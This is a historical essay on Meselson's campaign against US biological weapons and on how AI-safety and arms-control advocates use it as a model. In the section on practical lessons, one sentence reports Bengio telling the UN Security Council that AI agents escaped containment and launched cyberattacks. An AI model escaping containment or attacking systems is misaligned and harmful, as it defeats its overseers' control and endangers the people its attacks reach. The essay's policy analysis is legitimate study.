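# Matthew Meselson's campaign against biological weapons as a model for AI researchers

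## Meselson's campaign, the 1969 renunciation and the 1972 treaty

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard University, spent much of the 1960s trying to persuade the United States government to give up biological weapons. He was already known for an experiment, published with Franklin Stahl in 1958, that showed how DNA copies itself. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks of them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that commits its members to do the same, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

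Meselson gives his fullest account of the campaign in *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), a podcast interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies. Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, called the 1972 convention an inspiration for later weapons treaties. He asked what it could teach people who now want to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

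### The weapons and the American programme

A biological weapon uses a living organism, such as a bacterium or a virus, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. A chemical weapon poisons its victims with a manufactured substance such as nerve gas. Toxin weapons fall between the two. A toxin such as botulinum is a poison that a living thing produces, but it is not alive, and a chemist may be able to synthesize it.

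At a closed Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1969, Meselson explained how a biological attack would work (transcript in *Chemical and Biological Warfare*, 1969). A plane, missile or ship releases a fine mist of germs, the wind carries it over the target, and people breathe the particles deep into their lungs. They fall ill one to several days later. That delay makes germs a poor battlefield weapon, so planners considered them mainly for attacks on large areas. In theory a single aircraft could infect people across thousands of square miles, but the weather, how well the organisms survive in air and how well people resist infection vary so much that the same attack might kill nobody.

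The US Army developed these weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, tested them at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and in the South Pacific, and built a large production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Annual spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $8 million at the end of the Second World War to more than $100 million in fiscal year 1963, according to Wall Street Journal figures printed alongside Meselson's review of *Tomorrow's Weapons, Chemical and Biological* (1964). By 1969 Meselson understood the figure to be around $400 million.

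It is less clear how much the armed forces wanted the biological weapons. Meselson later recalled that hardly anyone did. Fort Detrick belonged to the Army's Materiel Command, which invents weapons and then has to find a service willing to buy them. The Air Force could not work out how many planes an attack would need, the Army feared infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted clean ships. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, Meselson even doubted that any biological weapon had ever become standard equipment. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes weapons systems that could spread lethal agents over vast areas and plans for using them in military and covert operations. The two accounts conflict on how far the weapons had progressed. They are easier to reconcile on how much the services wanted them, since a service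 can have plans for a weapon without much liking it.

### The gap in the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it did not limit acquiring or stockpiling them, as Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. A country could join, build an arsenal and keep it for retaliation. Many members, Britain among them, formally reserved the right to use the weapons against violators and against countries outside the treaty.

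The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. American diplomats had proposed the ban on gas at Geneva, and the Polish delegation had suggested adding bacteria, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion, the American Chemical Society and parts of the chemical industry then organized against ratification. The Senate debated the Protocol in 1926 without voting on it, and President Truman withdrew it in 1947. By September 1969 it had 84 parties, including every nuclear power except the United States. The US government's position on the Protocol had also become inconsistent. The Army stated in a manual that the Protocol did not bind the country, while the State Department wrote in 1967 that the Protocol's basic rule had become customary international law.

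### The argument from cheapness

Meselson began working on biological weapons in the summer of 1963, when the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, housed in the State Department building, hired him as one of six academic consultants. By his own account, the agency first assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, about which he knew nothing, and his boss let him switch to something closer to biology. He went to the Central Intelligence Agency to learn what other countries were doing, found that it knew very little, and then visited Fort Detrick.

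The two interviews give slightly different accounts of the visit. In one, the guide is Leroy Fothergill, an immunologist who had taught at Harvard Medical School, and in the other he is an unnamed colonel with a similar background. Both describe a seven-storey building with fake windows and the same exchange. Meselson asked what went on inside, and the guide said they made anthrax there. When Meselson asked why, the guide answered that biological weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones.

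Meselson decided that this was the best reason not to have biological weapons. He published the argument in October 1964, in a review of *Tomorrow's Weapons*, a book by a retired general who wanted a larger programme.

1. Tiny amounts of a biological agent could in principle attack a huge area, so a working weapon would offer mass destruction at very low cost.
2. Making one work is hard. It takes expensive research and large trials, some of them on people.
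3. Once one country has done that work, the knowledge will almost certainly spread, whatever secrecy surrounds it.
4. A cheap weapon of this kind adds little to a country that already has nuclear weapons, but it would give dozens of weaker countries, and perhaps private groups, a destructive power they now lack.
5. A great power therefore has an interest in seeing that nobody does the work, itself included. Its advantage, Meselson wrote, is "to keep war very expensive".

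The argument does not depend on a moral premise or on trust in the Soviet Union, which helps to explain its appeal to officials. In 1969 Senator Stuart Symington asked whether the United States should give up developing such weapons if the Soviets were working on them, and William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, asked whether they might be useful for retaliation. Meselson replied that germs do not damage missiles. A country that attacked the United States with anthrax would face the entire American nuclear force, intact, days before anyone fell ill. For the same reason, germs added nothing to America's own deterrent. Fulbright then asked what he would advise if the country had no other deterrent left. Meselson said that in that case he would advise developing them, so his conclusion holds only for a state that has a better deterrent.

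The weaker part of the argument is the claim that American restraint keeps the weapon from others, which depends on how hard the weapon is to invent independently. Meselson told the senators that even Switzerland or Israel could not make a reliable biological weapon without a large programme of research and testing. Decades later, in the Statecraft interview, he said that some biological weapons would not be very difficult to make, and that their spread is limited mainly by whether someone decides to have them. These statements need not contradict each other, since a crude weapon may be easy to make and a dependable one hard. But they imply that restraint works differently, by withholding know-how if that is the main obstacle, or by making the weapon look useless or disreputable if the main obstacle is the decision to have it.

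Meselson also hated to see biology, his own science, used to make weapons. And he feared a kind of war with no beginning or armistice, in which states quietly damaged one another's crops and health and nobody could tell war from peace.

### A protocol for stopping a weapons programme

Meselson says he took a yellow pad and wrote a protocol for ending the American programme, as a biologist lists the materials and then the steps in order before an experiment.

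Meselson's campaign began with the question of who could stop the American biological weapons program, and only the president could. But a president who goes against all of his advisers takes a risk, because if the decision turns out badly, everyone will learn that they warned him. So Meselson also had to make his case to the secretaries of defense and state, the head of the CIA, and the officials just beneath them. As a Harvard professor, he had access that few scientists have, because President Kennedy had brought many people from Harvard to Washington. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, was the dean who had hired him. Bundy promised to keep biological weapons out of the war plans, but that did not stop Fort Detrick from developing them.

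Meselson saw little use in talking privately with the weapons' developers, since the committed ones would not change their minds. He planned to beat them in public by knowing their subject better than they did, so he studied hard, learning how airborne microbes behave, how clouds diffuse, how germs cause disease and the history of the weapons. He later called this a "slightly underhanded way to win an argument", because it worked by making the experts look unwise.

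Meselson sought public support through Howard Simons, a Washington Post editor who had been a science journalist. Simons wrote down the names of the main science reporters at papers around the country, about 30 in all, and explained that they needed a story every week and would welcome this one. Meselson met or telephoned them all. In Congress, he started with legislative assistants, who were young, easy to see and always looking for something to bring their bosses.

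The account of the yellow pad relies on Meselson's memory, but letters from the time fit the plan. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, an index of that year's correspondence (CBW stands for chemical and biological warfare), lists letters to aides of three senators and exchanges with journalists at the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, *Science*, *Time* and CBS. Another of his recollections fits the evidence less well. He told Statecraft he had never written an article saying biological weapons were terrible and that people should worry about them, for fear of giving someone the idea. But the 1964 review publicly warned that they endangered world peace, and the newspaper campaign also drew public attention to them.

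### The petition of 1966–67

The most visible part of the campaign began on 19 September 1966, when Meselson and the Harvard biochemist John Edsall asked colleagues to sign a letter to President Johnson by 31 October (Edsall and Meselson, 1966). Kramer (1966) reported in the Harvard student newspaper, in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, that they had more than 5,000 signatures by 21 December. Four scientists, including Meselson and Edsall, took the petition to the White House on 14 February 1967.

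That day's press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), reported that the signers included 17 Nobel laureates and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences. The president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, counted 127 academy members in a memorandum to Johnson that afternoon. According to Hornig (1967), in *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the petition asked for a White House study of policy, an end to the use of anti-personnel and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam, and a declaration that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. A covering letter added that the country should join the Geneva Protocol. Meeting these demands would not have closed Fort Detrick, and the only weapons then in use that the petition opposed were chemical.

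Hornig told Johnson that the visitors had thought responsibly about the problem and were not covertly attacking the Vietnam policy. He suggested that the president announce a no-first-use policy, with exceptions for riot gas and herbicides. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had earlier agreed with such a statement but had not wanted to push it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The memorandum ends with two options for Johnson to approve or reject, but he marked neither.

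### The Senate and Henry Kissinger

Nixon took office in January 1969, and Meselson's best chances came that spring and summer. On 30 April he was the only witness at the closed hearing of the Foreign Relations Committee. He remembers that Fulbright invited him because of the quarrel over anti-ballistic missiles, though he mistakenly connects it with Ronald Reagan. The transcript broadly supports his memory. Fulbright cited a British treaty proposal and a new United Nations study as his official reasons, but he kept returning to missile defence and wondered aloud whether the Soviets could simply burst anthrax over American cities instead.

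The senators knew very little about the subject. Fulbright asked what a toxin was, and he asked several times whether "lethal" meant that people died. Meselson had written his statement at home from unclassified sources so that the committee could release it. On 23 June the committee printed the hearing with the secret passages cut.

His main request was ratification of the Geneva Protocol. He said that one president's policy does not bind the next, whereas a treaty would stop officials from proposing the use of some particular germ or gas, which they might otherwise do when a president was in the middle of a crisis. He told the committee that he saw no sense in stockpiling biological weapons, but that he was not asking the country to give up research, or even stockpiling "certain weapons". That is more cautious than the aim he describes in the interviews, to stop the whole programme. He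 may have been asking for what he thought he could get.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ran the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that prepared such decisions. His office at Harvard had been next to Meselson's laboratory, and the two had eaten in the same lunchroom and attended the same arms control seminar. Meselson recalls running into him on a ramp at Boston airport after the election. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson called them good friends in old age, but his letter to Kissinger the day after Nixon's announcement suggests a more distant relationship. In it, Meselson (1969) apologized for a New York Times article that had described him as Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. He wrote that he would be glad if this were true, but that he did not know where in Cambridge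 Kissinger had lived.

Still, Meselson did have access to Kissinger and the NSC staff. Kissinger thanked him in June 1969 for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and an NSC staff member wrote in July about a proposed paper on the Protocol. The NSC had already ordered the government's own study of chemical and biological policy on 28 May, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group delivered that study, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 15 October. Meselson's paper is dated September, after the study was ordered but before it was delivered.

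Meselson thought a paper that simply told a president what to do was of little use, because a president has to choose among options. "You've got to give every option a fair trial," he told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer, which meant making the best case for and against each one in very few pages. His 1969 paper, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, illustrates this approach. It examines, class by class, what the country would lose by promising not to use the weapons first.

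The paper concludes that lethal germ weapons would add nothing, because nuclear weapons already provide the deterrent. It finds a real use for germs that disable without usually killing. If unprotected enemy troops had trapped a large American force, an outbreak of disease behind their lines might slow them long enough for a rescue. The paper weighs this against the chance of killing far more people than intended, the risk of a wider germ war, and the fact that factories for disabling germs can make lethal ones. It acknowledges that tear gas can spare civilians when enemy soldiers are mixed in among them, but notes that most of the roughly 7,000 tons spread in Vietnam had served ordinary combat, often to drive people out of cover and into fire. The author's leaning is clear, but the paper includes the best arguments for the other side.

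### What Nixon decided

The announcement of 25 November went further on germs than the petition had asked, and less far on chemicals.

| Weapons | What the United States gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Development, production, stockpiling and all use | Research for defence |
| Lethal chemical | First use (a policy reaffirmed) | Stocks, for retaliation |
| Incapacitating chemical | First use (a new commitment) | Stocks, for retaliation |
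| Tear gas and herbicides | Nothing | Use in Vietnam |
| Toxin | Nothing at first; Nixon renounced them in February 1970 | – |

Buergenthal's *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* records that Nixon also said he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. Nixon backed the British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons as well. Fort Detrick turned to peaceful work, including cancer research.

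The permission for defensive research was broad. Kissinger's memorandum of the same day, which Wright quotes, allowed study of the offensive properties of germs where defence required it. As Wright observes, this made permission depend on the researcher's motive, which is hard to inspect. In a telegram to Nixon on 26 November, Meselson called the decision "extraordinarily wise and courageous" and urged him to seek the same renunciation from every other country. Historians still dispute why Nixon made the decision.

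### From the British draft to the convention

Britain came up with the idea for the treaty before Nixon became president. On 6 August 1968 it gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper, which Meselson later attached to his Senate testimony. The paper proposed dealing with chemical and biological weapons separately. Armies had used gas on a large scale and some governments felt they might need it again, but germ warfare was not an established method, and people found it even more abhorrent. A separate treaty on germ weapons could therefore go further than the Protocol and ban production as well as use.

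Britain acknowledged in the paper that verification, or checking that parties comply, was "not possible" in the usual sense. Medicine and veterinary science need the same organisms that weapons use, and a makeshift laboratory can grow them quickly and cheaply. Britain saw a choice between a treaty without inspections and no treaty at all. It suggested that a panel of experts under the United Nations might investigate complaints, and that governments should open relevant research to scrutiny.

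The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, which stalled the talks until the spring of 1971, when Moscow proposed a draft on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by signalling that Washington would now negotiate. The conference finished the text that September. The convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until that year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1972) had supported the protocol's aims in 1971 but asked Nixon to reconsider his view that it allowed tear gas and herbicides in war.

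The BWC bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, and it requires members to destroy any they have. Members may still keep germs and toxins in types and amounts justified by a peaceful purpose. Wright says that until the missile agreement that came into force in 1988, the BWC was the only treaty of modern times to outlaw possession of a weapon as well as its use.

The 1972 treaty has no formal verification system. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain, and Meselson describes a kind of challenge inspection that nobody has carried out. He later joined an American delegation to talks on adding a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed after the United States withdrew. He still thinks the treaty is worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet arms negotiator. When a government committee discusses starting a secret programme, someone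 from the foreign ministry can ask what happens if the other side finds out, and a leader caught lying to another leader can no longer deal with him. The Soviet government nevertheless ran a large secret programme despite having signed the treaty.

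## The case for Meselson as a model for AI researchers

Most of the case for Meselson as a model comes from the Future of Life Institute, which first made the comparison without naming him. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), launched that July by AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The signatories argued that such weapons need no rare or costly materials, so if one major power developed them, every army could soon mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would find them on the black market. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in making weapons and who have "broadly supported" the treaties against chemical and biological ones. They also feared that weapons work would tarnish their field and turn the public against AI in general.

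That history is slightly oversimplified, because the American Chemical Society helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. Chemical companies did later support a treaty against chemical weapons. Meselson told Statecraft that "chemistry" had become a bad word after *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, and the companies liked the idea of appearing as opponents of chemical weapons. His account is better evidence for the letter's point about reputation than for any natural reluctance among chemists.

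In 2019 the institute gave Meselson its $50,000 Future of Life Award, a prize for heroic acts that carried personal risk and went unrewarded at the time. The first two awards had gone to the families of Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, whom the institute credits with preventing nuclear war. In *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019), Max Tegmark said that people associate biotechnology with saving lives because Meselson "helped draw a clear red line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of biology". He called this an inspiration for those who want a similar line in AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

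### Stigma where inspection is weak

In his podcast conversation with Meselson, Tegmark said that people often dismiss a ban on autonomous weapons because nobody can think of a good way to verify it, but that they could have said the same about the BWC. Meselson replied that verification can work without finding every hidden weapon, as long as a government fears that foreign intelligence or an informer on its own side will expose one and that a heavy penalty will follow.

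Tegmark then added stigma as a second deterrent. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he teaches, think of cures when they hear the word "biology". Anyone at MIT who secretly tried to make a biological weapon would struggle to recruit a single graduate student. He told the Future of Life Institute that a similar stigma against autonomous weapons would be powerful "even absent the ability to do perfect verification", and Meselson agreed.

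The argument is plausible because a weapons programme needs skilled people, who can refuse to work on it. But it is strongest where scientists are free to refuse, and the Soviet Union found enough biologists for a large secret programme after signing the treaty. It is also unclear how much of the stigma came from the ban, because people already found germ weapons more abhorrent than gas when Britain proposed the treaty.

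### Which precedents AI advocates use

In 2023 Emilia Javorsky, a physician who worked for the same institute, drew a broader lesson from the biological precedent in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*. She argued that the public first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb, then through the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and never fully accepted nuclear power, even though it kills far fewer people than oil. Biology went better, in her view. The superpowers agreed in the BWC that germ weapons served nobody, research continued under strict safety rules, and the field later produced the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. She concluded that regulation had protected biotechnology from a backlash, and she supported a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI so that governments could start making rules.

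Javorsky's argument combines two kinds of control that are separate in biology. The BWC bans hostile use and permits peaceful research, while drug regulators decide which medicines companies may sell. A pause on powerful AI systems would restrict the technology itself, whatever its purpose, and the treaty is not a precedent for that.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to Meselson's reasoning. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in the journal Issues in Science and Technology, he did not name Meselson but cited the 1966 petition to President Johnson as a warning, which Nixon later heeded, against cheap weapons of mass extermination. Russell hoped the United States and Britain would see that they had already accepted the argument against small autonomous weapons.

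Other advocates prefer nuclear history. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control, as Meselson did. They chose the nuclear precedent because the stakes are comparable, it offers the longest record of rival superpowers agreeing on measures they could verify, and AI researchers already know its basic ideas. They use the BWC mainly as a warning. They argue that its members never agreed on a verification system because so many governments and companies were involved, the ability to do the research had spread, and most of it also had peaceful uses, and they expect military AI to be harder still.

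They cite the Pugwash Conferences, a series of international meetings on arms control, as their example of scientists helping to reduce the nuclear danger. Meselson went to at least one. He told Statecraft that he drove Henry Kissinger around there because Kissinger didn't have a car.

The campaign to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, also uses nuclear weapons as a precedent. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a "trust but verify" agreement and cited the absence of any nuclear detonation in war since 1945. He argued that governments could monitor a ban because only a few companies make the advanced chips and satellites can see the data centres. One of his main arguments, that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself,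 building superintelligence, resembles Meselson's, though he mentioned neither Meselson nor the BWC.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that he wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (*‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, AFP via BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Of these advocates, only Tegmark presents Meselson by name as a model. The 2015 letter, Javorsky and Russell cite the biological weapons precedent without mentioning him, and Fujimoto and Benz, Miotti and Bengio argue mainly from nuclear weapons. Even praise of Meselson published outside the institute can come from the institute. *Matthew Meselson Receives Future of Life Award for Work to Ban Bioweapons*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, is a copy of the institute's press release.

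### The practical lessons

When Statecraft asked Meselson what chemical and biological deterrence could teach people worried about AI, he said only that he had never worked on deterrence. In his papers, he had argued that governments should not have the weapons in the first place. But his campaign suggests at least four practical lessons for AI researchers: to know the subject better than their opponents, to argue from the state's own interest, to reach the people who decide, and to have the argument ready before those people want it.

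Meselson's story supports the last lesson well. In 1963 he wrote papers inside the arms control agency, and they had little effect. Then the West German defence minister asked for authority to fire the American chemical weapons stored in Germany. The subject moved from Meselson, a summer consultant, to a committee that included the secretaries of state and defense, and officials began to read his papers.

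Recent events have created openings of this kind in AI. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, and according to Miotti this led the Trump administration to set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release. In October, after several security incidents, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

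Russell's experience is a harder test of the first two lessons. In 2015 he spoke as a technical expert at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Arms control groups said such weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. Russell told the diplomats that all the components already existed. Two years later the Russian ambassador still called the weapons science fiction. By 2020, according to a UN report that Russell cites, Turkish-made Kargu drones had autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya.

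Russell was right about the technology, and he also argued from national interest. He warned that a shipping container might one day hold a million tiny armed drones, which would give anyone who could afford them a weapon of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the presentation, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who built AI weapons. Meselson had also argued from national interest, but about a weapon that, by his account, the armed services hardly wanted. Expertise and an appeal to self-interest may persuade a government that is already half willing, but have little effect on one that thinks it would lose an advantage.

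Formal access, at least, is easier to get than it was. Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, in a speech he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. But Meselson's advice to "go to the top" meant more than getting a hearing. He doubted he could have gone to the top himself without knowing Kissinger, and said that even very distinguished people find it hard.

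### Publicity or private persuasion

Meselson's example supports both seeking and avoiding publicity. He courted science journalists in the 1960s, yet in old age he told Statecraft that his view had always been "keep it quiet", and that press warnings about biological weapons might do more harm than good.

Meselson went to the newspapers to stop a biological weapons programme that the United States already had. His advice fits a different situation, in which the leading powers have renounced a weapon. There are then fewer programmes for publicity to stop, and it may still give someone the idea of developing the weapon.

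By that reasoning, AI campaigners have little to gain from keeping quiet about AI in general, because governments already want autonomous weapons and the leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Meselson's later advice applies better to details, such as how to use a model for a particular kind of attack.

It also raises an awkward question about how campaigners describe the danger. In 2017 Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film funded by the Future of Life Institute. In one of its two storylines, an arms company's chief executive pitches a tiny drone that can pick out and kill chosen people. Millions watched the film, and many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the presentation was real. A film that frightens voters might also attract buyers. Russell offers no evidence that this one did, and the manufacturer of the Kargu had revealed its drone earlier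 that year. Miotti's warning that superintelligence could overpower a country's security forces carries a similar risk, since a general might take it as a reason to build superintelligence first.

Private persuasion has not worked better so far. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a compromise. They considered banning only weapons below a certain size, which would rule out swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles, offered a precedent. Russell thought such a deal better than nothing, but he worried that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill. That concession would give up much of the stigma Tegmark's argument relies on. By 2022 Russell judged that policy advocacy, public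 outreach and small expert meetings had all "yielded little progress".

### Inside or outside the companies

Meselson had an unusual combination of access and independence. The government gave him a Top Secret clearance and the separate "Q" clearance for nuclear weapons. Congress had insisted on high clearances at the arms control agency because it feared leaks, and he recalled that colleagues there could therefore talk to one another about anything. He could tour Fort Detrick and then go back to Harvard, where neither his salary nor his research depended on biological weapons.

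Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Bengio wants those who put safety first to resign. His open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), is addressed to researchers he trained or influenced. In it he admits that he once played down his colleagues' warnings. He says that "motivated reasoning" led him to believe what allowed him to continue the work he loved, until the release of ChatGPT made this too hard to keep up.

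This confession only partly supports his advice. Bengio spent most of his career at a university, and by his own account his love of the work misled him. A researcher who leaves a company gives up the salary and the shares but may still love the work.

Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that some of the people at Fort Detrick did not want to be there, but that he thought it was not really possible to tell them to quit. He opposed the programme from outside. His campaign is therefore a precedent for the independent critic, but it provides little evidence about whether mass resignations would help.

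One argument for worried employees to stay at AI companies is that they can see things outsiders cannot. The government owned Fort Detrick, so a government clearance was enough to get Meselson in. Private companies are driving AI, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and a professor who wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually depends on the company's cooperation. If the most worried employees leave, they can no longer see the newest systems or influence how the company tests them, and their colleagues may be less inclined to object. But employees who stay may have to keep quiet about what they know, and the company can cite their presence as a sign that it takes safety seriously.

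Company scientists did help negotiate the later Chemical Weapons Convention. Meselson told Statecraft that Monsanto and DuPont released two employees from their normal duties to work on it. The two employees helped work out what inspectors could look at and whether they could take samples, which diplomats knew little about. They also wanted to protect their industry. But by then the companies favoured a treaty, so the example shows that insiders can help design checks once their employers have accepted the aim. It gives less reason to expect that insiders can talk an employer out of building something.

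Today, the nearest equivalent to Meselson's position may be an expert who tests models for a government, with access to the systems and no shares in the company. But American reviews of new models are voluntary, so companies can decide how much these experts see.

### What the autonomous weapons campaign has achieved

According to Russell, 4,667 AI researchers signed the 2015 letter, as did nearly 27,000 other people. The number of AI researchers is close to the number of scientists who had signed Meselson's petition by the end of 1966. The letter influenced the governments whose decisions mattered most about as little as the petition influenced Johnson.

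Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By early 2022, Russell wrote, 30 countries supported a treaty banning the weapons, but the United States and Russia had prevented any discussion of binding rules.

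Support has grown since. A group of government experts finished its work in September 2026 with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations. That autumn 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the same campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement. These figures do not measure the same thing as Russell's 30, since a binding agreement need not be a ban.

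Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the conference open negotiations. Løvold (2026), who works for the advocacy group Lex International, wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters gave up a firm commitment to a binding treaty in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

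The final text gives countries until 2028 to produce an outcome that may or may not be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". Tegmark called it an "empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and said the weapons were already killing civilians. Other activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own had seen only limited use.

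The campaigners against autonomous weapons have copied Meselson's petition and his argument about how cheap the weapons are. But the United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty talks succeeded, while no major military power has given up autonomous weapons. The campaign has therefore needed the consent of the governments that most want to keep them. Tegmark now urges supporters to take the issue to another forum. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join it.

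## How much the scientists' advocacy decided the 1969 outcome

The main reason Nixon gave for renouncing germ weapons was that their consequences would be massive, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. Historians have found this explanation insufficient. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel devoted a chapter to Meselson in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book about scientists in politics. Jonathan Tucker, in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), also credits Meselson and other scientific advisers, but emphasizes television reports and foreign opinion as well.

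Wright thinks the precise reasons for the 1969 decision "remain obscure". She lists the weapons' doubtful military value, scientists' unease about military uses of the new biology, and a "possibly decisive" fear that cheap weapons would strengthen weak countries. To illustrate that fear she quotes Meselson, without naming him, as writing in 1964 that great powers gain by keeping war expensive.

If Nixon would have given up biological weapons anyway, Meselson's campaign is a poor model. Government papers from 1969 help show how likely that was.

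### Accidents with gas

In March 1968 nerve gas drifted out of Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The Army at first denied having tested anything, then paid for the animals without accepting blame. On 4 February 1969 NBC broadcast a documentary about the sheep and the Army's practice of dumping unwanted gas at sea. Congressman Richard McCarthy watched it with his wife, who asked what he knew about the subject. He told her he knew nothing, then began to investigate.

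When Nixon briefly mentioned the weapons that spring, the New York Times called it a rare departure from officials' "policy of deep silence", in an editorial of 7 April listed in the chronology CBW Events. The Army then planned to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete gas across the country for dumping in the Atlantic. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported that Congress halted the shipment after a public outcry. In July the Wall Street Journal revealed an accident with a chemical bomb on Okinawa, where the United States had been keeping gas without the Japanese government's knowledge.

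Congress reacted strongly that summer. Wright recounts that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research, and that in August senators added limits on open-air testing and demanded reports every six months.

These scandals were about gas, yet Nixon kept most of the chemical weapons and gave up the biological ones. Public alarm explains why the administration wanted to review its policy, but does not fully explain the result. At the NSC meeting of 18 November, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, complained that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, and he thought the country needed chemical weapons as a deterrent. Giving up biological weapons might therefore protect the chemical ones from public opposition. Mauroni (2014) reprinted the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.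 Kissinger's order of 25 November began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare", and two weeks later Laird was still scolding colleagues for using it.

Foreign pressure seems to have mattered less. According to a short Nixon Foundation account, Britain sent word that a treaty would be possible if the United States acted firmly. But the briefing paper that Kissinger gave Nixon on 17 November presented the treaty as a consequence of the weapons decision. Under that paper's analysis, the United States could support the British draft if it kept only defensive research, and would otherwise have to oppose the draft or seek major changes. At the meeting Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, saw no immediate problem with the treaty as long as the American position looked cooperative. Britain probably helped most by proposing to deal with germs separately from gas, which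 Laird also wanted.

Criticism over Vietnam worked in a similar way. Nixon wanted to join the Geneva Protocol, but he told the meeting that "we need tear gas and will use it". Wright sees the outcome as partly a compromise that conceded the least useful weapons to critics but kept herbicides and tear gas for the war.

### The review from April to November

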